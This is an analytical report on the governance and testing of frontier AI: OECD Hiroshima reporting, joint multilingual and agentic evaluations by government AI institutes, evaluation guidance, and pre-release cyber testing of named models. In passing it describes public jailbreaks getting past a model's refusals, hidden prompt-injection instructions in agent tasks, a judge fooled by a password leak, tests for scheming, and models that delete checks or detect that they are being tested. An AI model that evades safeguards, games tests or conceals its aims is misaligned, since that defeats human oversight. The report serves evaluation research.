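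The code sets no thresholds and no minimum amount of testing. It doesn't define independence, so a contractor whom the developer chooses, pays and binds to secrecy might qualify as independent. It also doesn't specify how much access outside testers should have, how long before release testing should start, or what result should stop a release. The nearest thing to a stopping rule is a sentence against developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but nobody is responsible for deciding which risks are substantial. A developer could claim to follow the code after an afternoon of red teaming. In the Seoul commitments, seven months later, companies at least agreed to set their own thresholds.

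Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The G7 wanted guidance that companies could follow while governments worked on more lasting rules, and that each country could apply in its own way. It also promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, GPAI and others, which led to the company reports.

### From a code to a questionnaire

The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies apply the code, in line with a ministerial declaration in Trento in March 2024. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit.

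The fullest independent study of the scheme is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven groups:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
3. public reports on AI systems
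4. company governance and incidents
5. labelling of AI-generated content
6. safety research
7. benefits to society

The questions about testing closely follow the wording of the code. Companies describe how they test whether a model is fit to leave the development stage, whether and how they use independent outside experts, and how test results affect what they do next. The very first question is how the company defines "unreasonable risks", a term the G7 used in the code without defining, so governments left the definition to the companies. The OECD did not ask for any test results, or whether a company had ever held back a model because of one.

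Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation may report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its AI policy website and lists the organisation, with its logo, under what it calls the HAIP Brand.

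The OECD's staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, so evidence of a false answer would have to come from somebody else, such as a journalist or a former employee. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish. It may also request extra submissions between annual reports, and it may delist a company that doesn't supply these in time, lets its report lapse, gives information it knows to be inaccurate, or behaves in ways that contradict its report. A company that never reports faces no penalty and simply doesn't appear on the list.

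### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. Bogen and colleagues analysed 24 of them. Japanese organisations wrote nine of these and American ones seven. Canadian and German organisations wrote two each, and the other four reports were Danish, Israeli, Romanian and South Korean. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, while three had fewer than ten. One was a South Korean school, whose 14-page report was four pages longer than Anthropic's.

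In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which has separate questions for developers of models, developers of applications, and deployers (organisations that put AI to use). The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 reports from 2026, but only about 20 came from organisations on the pledge list. Ten of the 35 reports were French, up from none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Nine of the first 25 organisations to report, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed a second report by the end of November.

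Only a few of these reports matter for the validation of frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon reported in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again in 2026, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them. France's Mistral AI pledged a report but had not published one by the end of November. Neither Meta, xAI nor any Chinese developer has ever appeared on the list. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are probably not eligible, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI.

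### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and emphasised progress in its summary. It said many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a commentary for the legal news service MLex, pointed out that the same reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure.

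Bogen and colleagues found that the reports varied in length from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on models. This makes the reports hard to use as evidence about any one release. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, and a general statement that it tests its models does not show that it tested the latest one properly.

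Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. Many described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny, which also had the most staff to write a good answer, gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to their own policy documents.

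OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) takes several paragraphs to answer the question about testing whether a model is fit to leave development. More than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch, with access to versions from different stages of training over several months. OpenAI also names the American and British government institutes, METR, and Apollo, a private testing organisation. For the o1 model, it says that Apollo tested for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) and METR tested for autonomy and the ability to do AI research.

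Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website. Anthropic answered seven of the eight questions on risk evaluation in this way. (The answer to the eighth is "yes".)

Anthropic publishes long technical documents about its models, and a reader who followed the link in its answer might find more than OpenAI put in its own, so the answers don't show that OpenAI tested more. But Anthropic can change the linked page at any time, which makes the report a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025. Anyone who wants to compare the two companies also has to do the research separately, which defeats the purpose of a common questionnaire.

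OpenAI's answer is better because outsiders can check parts of it. METR and Apollo could object publicly if they hadn't done the work. But the answer gives the number of red teamers without their findings, so readers can't tell whether all of them got past the safeguards or none did. It also omits whether any finding delayed or changed the release.

On thresholds, OpenAI repeats what its High and Critical levels require of the company, but not what a model must be able to do to reach them, which is in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic again refers readers to its Transparency Hub.

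### Is an unchecked report worth having?

Supporters mainly claim that the scheme produces comparable information, costs little, and works across legal systems. The OECD (2025) promised comparable information at the launch, but the first round mostly failed to provide it. Version 2.0 should do better. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in a French technology magazine, reports that the new version has more closed questions, with set answers to choose from. These answers are easier to compare but less informative. For example, if every frontier developer ticks "yes" for outside testing, a reader learns almost nothing from comparing them. Bogen and colleagues had already complained that too many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and suggested asking for explanations and measurements as well.

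The claim about cost is stronger, at least for governments and big companies. The OECD needs no laboratory, security clearances or access to models, and a company can reuse existing documents. Small firms find the work harder, which is one reason for the simpler second version. But the reports are also weaker evidence because they are so easy to produce. If a careless developer can file the same reassuring paragraph as easily as a careful one, customers can't use it to tell the two apart. The paragraph would be stronger evidence if a false answer were likely to be found out and punished, or if it included details that only a company that had done the work could supply.

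The scheme's clearest advantage is its reach. Companies in Canada, India, Japan and Romania have answered the same questionnaire without waiting for national legislation, and 57 countries now belong to a group that supports the Hiroshima process. But Hersey notes that companies emphasised EU legislation when they explained their approach to governance, so some of the good practice in the voluntary reports may exist because of binding law.

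The main objection is that a company's unchecked description of itself is not validation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the framework voluntary, self-attested and unverified in *Unmitigated?*, a study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Their results also suggest what companies leave out when they choose their own topics. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk in their public documents, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample includes only companies that were listed in December 2025, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

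The OECD warns on its website that it doesn't review or verify the companies' reports, and that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. It argues that openness builds trust and lets companies learn from one another. Preparing a report can also help the company itself, even if no outsider reads it. For example, an employee asked to describe how the firm handles incidents may discover that nobody is in charge of them.

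This reply is partly fair, since the disclaimer makes clear that a listing is not a safety certificate. But the OECD (2026) also presents the framework as a contribution to "monitoring the application" of the code, and monitoring requires some way to discover that a company is not complying.

Climate policy is the best precedent for starting with voluntary reports. Saeri and colleagues recount that companies first disclosed their emissions in inconsistent formats. A common framework followed in 2017, and some governments later made disclosure compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. That reduction followed a legal duty, though, and an auditor could recalculate the reported tonnes from fuel bills. AI developers don't yet have a comparable unit. The closest candidates are probably figures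 such as the time a skilled red team needs to get past a model's safeguards, or the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks, and the original questionnaire required neither.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports name any independent auditor and state which parts the auditor checked, when, and with what findings. They also suggest that governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. Without the audits, companies could gain more from writing a good report than from testing their systems well. Companies may also resist stronger comparison. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had reported and, according to Bogen and colleagues, met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

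## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

Two competent teams can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, so a company can report its results honestly and still mislead readers. Since 2024, ten government-backed institutes and offices have run tests together to measure these differences and find their causes.

The AI institutes form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI, the American member, founded the group in November 2024. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety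 Institutes, but by February 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation, although the first joint test had also been about method. UK AISI coordinates the Network in 2026.

The Network can't require developers to hand over a model, publish a result or delay a release. Some members can do more at home. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, and the British and American institutes test some unreleased models by agreement with the companies. But the first two joint exercises used only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes,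 2025) warned against treating the results as a sign that any model was safe or fit for release. All these models are now old, and their scores are useful mainly as evidence about the tests.

### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU compares performance across fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores for the first two:

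| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. They shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they allowed the model for its reasoning. Singapore's correction changed about 83 of the 1,319 test answers from wrong to right. More than 60% of the errors Singapore had first recorded came from the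 test setup.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams wrote different prompts on purpose. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "1066" and the model writes "in the year 1066". The usual scoring program ignores "the", so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.5. A prompt that asked for the shortest answer would double the score without making the model better at reading. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team.

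Both scores are correct. The British prompt is closer to what a casual user might type, so somebody choosing a model for office work may want that score. The American prompt better shows what the model can do at its best, which a government worried about dangerous abilities needs to know. A published score is of little use to either of them unless the prompt is published with it.

Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did much better in English than in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of this gap may have come from the test, because the worked examples were in English for every language. The Network suggested writing the examples in each language next time.

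### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

The second exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set.

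Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin runs on slightly different computing setups. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people then graded the same answers. Repeated trial runs in a few languages had looked consistent enough that the main results use a single run per language.

Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, though on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Scores were lowest on jailbreaks, where at least one model answered acceptably only about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The testers probably lowered the jailbreak scores by putting the operator's instructions and the attack in a single message, which made it harder for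 the models to distinguish whose instructions had priority.

The Japanese results show how much an automated judge can change a score. On 400 prompts, human reviewers rejected 81 of one model's answers and the judge rejected only 41, so the model scored about 80% with human grading and 90% with the judge. For the other model, the reviewers rejected 30 answers and the judge 11, for scores of 92.5% and about 97%. The judge made both models look safer and narrowed the gap between them from about 13 percentage points to 7.5.

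Human reviewers also rejected every answer the judge rejected, so Vij and colleagues consider the judge promising as a screening tool. But a safety screen must miss few bad answers, and the judge missed 40 of 81 from one model and 19 of 30 from the other. An evaluator who sent only the flagged answers to human reviewers would never catch the missed ones. The true gap between the judge and the human reviewers may be wider, because the reviewers could see the judge's grades, which may have influenced their own.

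The judge's most common mistake was accepting harmful answers because they began with a warning. In a stranger case, from a French test, the prompt instructed the model not to reveal the password "Delta012". When asked for the password, the model replied that it couldn't reveal it, but could remind the user that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge marked the attack as failed, even though the reply had revealed the password. The judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

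Translation affected scores in less obvious ways. One prompt relied on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* still being in copyright. The Canadian reviewer, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything illegal. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. A French answer passed a jailbreak test only because the model decoded a cipher wrongly and never understood the forbidden question, so a more capable model might have failed.

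In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a private benchmark built by France. It gave the model ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts before they started, which made it quicker to compare results.

### Agents in 2025

The third exercise covered agents. The European Commission reported that the results appeared in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cybersecurity.

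For the first strand, the institutes prepared a set of simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. In a third group, an ordinary request contained a hidden risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

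Averaged across languages, a large closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model 23%. The pass rate mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed not only if it did harm but also if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work a tool. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in failed execution. An agent that couldn't complete a malicious task might therefore become more dangerous once it learned to use its tools. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way from chance alone.

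The human reviewers and the two automated judges disagreed more than in the chat exercise, by 15% to 36% for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers, so an evaluator can't correct an automated score by subtracting a fixed amount. France tried a simpler prompt for the judge. The original prompt required the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

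In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran a common baseline on two open models, labelled E and F. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. This makes causes easier to find than comparing final scores, because several settings had differed at once in the pilot. The models attempted 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark, ten times each.

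Changing the agent's prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, but temperature did, for one of the models. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

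If the best candidate has a probability of 90% and ten poor ones have 1% each, the model picks a poor one only about 0.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.55, but about 17% of the time at 1.15, the highest setting in the exercise. An agent makes thousands of such choices in a long task. Some variety helps it find new approaches, but too much leads it to make mistakes.

Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures, but Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was less sensitive to temperature because its other settings already excluded the least likely tokens. Korea had varied the temperature for a different model in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect. A temperature that has no significant effect on one test can therefore distort the results of another.

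Results also depend on how testers count attempts. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its average score on that task is 20%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which testers call pass@10, is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The average is more informative about an assistant that gets one try, while pass@10 is better suited to assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

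Model E used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget barely helped. Both models gained little beyond one million tokens. However, the Network's later guidance refers evaluators to UK AISI work in which larger budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks. A fixed budget based on the 2025 results could therefore make a newer model look less capable than it is.

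### The guidance of July 2026

CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives voluntary advice to outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically.

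The Network's guidance does not cover safeguard tests, human uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out the problems specific to agents, although much of its advice applies to agents too. Of the Network's three exercises, only the pilot falls clearly within the scope of this guidance.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. For example, they could test the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which is more specific than "scientific ability". Then they should survey the available benchmarks and read some of the questions. They should check that a benchmark is hard enough to separate the models, has enough questions for a reliable result, and is unlikely to have been in the training data. GSM8K is no longer hard enough, since scores near 96% leave little room to tell good models apart.

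To make results comparable, the International Network recommends that evaluators always grade answers with the same criteria and the same judge. Whether they should also use identical prompts depends on the purpose of the test. If they want to compare each model's best performance, a prompt that suits only one model makes the comparison unfair. The pilot's SQuAD2.0 scores show why evaluators have to make this choice before testing.

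The most detailed advice is about elicitation. Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate groups, using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the final score. Tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and most serious mistakes.

For example, suppose a model with a true success rate of 70% takes a test of 100 questions. Chance moves its score by about 4.6 points (one standard deviation). An evaluator then tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the best result. If the errors were independent, that result would average about 79%, nine points too high. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the prompts share the same questions. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the inflation, but if only 25 of the 100 questions remain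 for this final test, the standard deviation doubles to about nine points. The Network says its percentages for splitting the questions are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. For Cybench, which has 40 tasks, the usual split would leave 8 to 12 for the final test.

Evaluators should also record the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, whether safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model. The same weights can perform differently on different servers, for example if a provider has compressed them to save memory. Answers can vary from run to run even at temperature zero.

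Besides the average score, evaluators should log every prompt and answer, the automated judge's reasoning, the model version and the exact version of the test code. They should also label each run so that nobody later mistakes a trial for the final test. This kind of record allowed Singapore to find and correct its GSM8K error.

Debugging starts with small trial runs and continues throughout the test. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures, and look for models that cheat by finding answers online or deleting checks they can't pass. They should report any sign that a model detected it was being tested, but shouldn't treat the absence of such signs as proof that it didn't. They should also compare early results with the developer's own, which would have helped in the pilot, where Singapore's first GSM8K score was seven points below the roughly 97% Meta had reported. Evaluators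 should use this comparison only to find mistakes, because if they keep adjusting a test until it matches the company's figure, their evidence is no longer independent.

Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that CAISI released for public comment early in 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. According to ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, the guide has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance covers the first two and adds detail on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. It leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator needs both documents.

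### Three papers on open questions

Individual members have written papers on some of the questions left open in February. The Singapore institute deals with testing whole systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises Singapore's advice, which is to identify the risks of the particular use, build a realistic test environment and representative data, and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it. For example, a bank's assistant might give a customer the right balance after opening three other people's accounts. It would pass a test of its final answer but fail one that also examined its steps. Singapore recommends combining fixed rules, automated judges and human reviewers. In the bank's case, a simple rule can detect the wrong account numbers and leave people to judge subtler problems.

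*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty of the results, and any ties to the developer, such as payment or a government institute's reliance on a company's goodwill for access.

Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may not be better. This warning is useful, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If another model got the same 83 questions right and ten more, its interval would be about 86% to 97%, which still overlaps with the first. Yet if the two models were equally good, all ten disagreements would favour the same model only 0.2% of the time.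 Evaluators should therefore publish results for each question where they safely can, or at least make the question-by-question comparison themselves.

The idea of selective disclosure also comes from this paper. Canada recommends withholding dangerous datasets, working attacks, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. Trusted governments can see more, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators can still publish how they built and checked a secret dataset, perhaps with harmless examples.

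Members of the Network can reduce the public's need to trust secret tests by checking one another's work. The second exercise set a precedent when Britain ran a benchmark that France had kept private. A second institute could confirm, without publishing any questions, that they make sense and that the score is repeatable. This is less convincing than publishing the test, particularly if both governments want the same result, but much better than relying on one institute's word.

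When money, time and staff are short, France's INESIA recommends that evaluators who know which decision their work will inform start with light tests and investigate further only where they find a signal. This saves money, but a light test can easily miss something. If an agent succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, three attempts will all fail about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). A quick negative result is therefore a poor reason to stop when the possible harm is severe. INESIA also wants evaluators to state such limits in their reports.

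### From guidance to a formal standard

The Network's guidance and formal standards are both voluntary, but customers can write a formal standard into contracts, laboratories can seek accreditation to it, and legislators can refer to it. (The EU has its own system of harmonised standards for this purpose.) International standards are usually developed through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. SC 42 is their joint committee on AI.

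For the Network's guidance to be adopted, a national body, such as the American National Standards Institute, would normally have to propose a project. If enough members voted for it and offered experts, a working group would write a draft and revise it after comments from the committee. National bodies would then vote on the text. It passes this stage if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years. A member can save time by submitting an existing document directly for the vote by national bodies. A technical specification, which is a less final kind of publication, also needs fewer steps.

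SC 42 has already published or started several relevant documents:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well machine-learning models sort items into classes | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published 2025 |
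| Other parts of ISO/IEC 42119 | Verification and validation, red teaming, and text-generating systems | In preparation in 2025 |

ISO/IEC 42001, the best known of these, lets a company get a certificate for its management procedures, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular model passed a test. The 42119 series is the most natural place for the Network's advice. The overview of that series is general and doesn't replace detailed instructions on how to elicit a frontier model's abilities or check an automated judge.

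The best argument for letting the institutes lead is that they learned about text limits and unreliable judges firsthand, by running tests, comparing logs and finding their own mistakes. They can also move faster than ISO, having gone from a list of agreed points to detailed guidance in about five months. Their guidance is free, while most ISO standards cost money. The institutes also don't sell models, whereas many of the experts on standards committees are paid by companies. Industry already uses the institutes' findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has cited the multilingual exercise as evidence that automated judges can differ materially from human experts.

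However, the Network's ten members can't represent the whole world. China takes part in SC 42 but doesn't belong to the Network, and neither does India or Brazil. The members' governments also have aims besides good measurement. NIST states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A country outside the Network could reasonably want a vote before it adopted those practices as a neutral standard. Institutes that rely on developers for early access may also avoid rules that the companies strongly dislike.

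A standard can also make advice permanent before it is reliable. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, but the Network's results on token budgets were out of date much sooner. Rigid reporting rules could also encourage people to game the tests, according to ISED. These are good reasons to standardise only the parts that are unlikely to change, such as keeping full logs, testing on fresh questions, and reporting settings and uncertainty. The national bodies could vote on those parts, while the institutes keep revising their advice on prompts, budgets and automated judges as models change.

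## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes also test models before their public release, whereas the International Network's first two exercises used models that anyone could download. No national law in either country requires developers to provide unreleased models, so the institutes rely on agreements with them. The institutes began with two joint tests in late 2024. The testing has since grown and developed closer ties to the intelligence agencies, and in the United States most of it now happens out of public view.

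### The first joint tests

In August 2024 CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it joined UK AISI in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 shortly afterwards. Both tests covered biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. The institutes gave the developers their findings before release and published reports afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report on it followed on 18 December.

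The American team tested o1 on Cybench, the same 40 hacking tasks that appeared in the Network's later exercises. It solved 18 tasks (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best earlier model the team tried. Claude had solved 13. The 95% confidence interval for o1's score runs from about 29% to 62%, so the result was enough to place o1 among the stronger models of its day at hacking, but not to rank it precisely.

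The safeguard results were clearer. Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's refusals in most of the cases the American team tried. Anthropic still released the model because it had judged that the model wasn't capable enough to need the company's stricter protections.

The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary. They had limited time and resources, and warned that more of either might have changed their conclusions. They made no recommendation for or against release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements behind the tests didn't provide for publishing results and didn't include every frontier developer.

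### What CAISI gets from developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators could use material that they couldn't put on a company's servers, such as details of a real weapon or a software flaw known only to the government. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

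By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not yet released. NIST did not name the models or give scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests found any problems or led to any fixes.

CAISI's work has since become harder to follow. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June on a White House directive that curbed CAISI's work. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that, since August, members of Congress had been asking why. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It hired a director in April, but he left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

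Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published results, outsiders could not tell whether the findings had been changed.

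The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order instructing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI still issues general guidance under the new name, including ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing.

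CAISI has also helped to build a benchmark, which Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, announced in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and they weren't noticeably more willing to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low. These results are useful evidence about models in general, but they don't replace a report on whether CAISI found anything wrong with a particular model before its release.

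### What UK AISI has measured

UK AISI publishes results for named models, and its tests of cyber capability are the best known. One kind is a set of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, such as breaking a cipher or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent has to break into through a long series of steps.

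One range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. It has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. A model could do well on the narrow tasks and still fail on a range, because a range also requires keeping track of earlier findings and recovering when a route is blocked.

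The results that drew most attention concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first shared with only about 50 organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up from previous models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that performance was still improving at the testers' limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with a larger budget might therefore do better than the published results.

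OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next and passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level narrow tasks, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished that range six times. It also finished Cooling Tower three times, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no model, including the earlier Mythos Preview, had finished Cooling Tower before.

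Ten attempts is a small sample. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate, the range of true rates consistent with the result at that level.

| Model | Range | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 | 3% to 56% |
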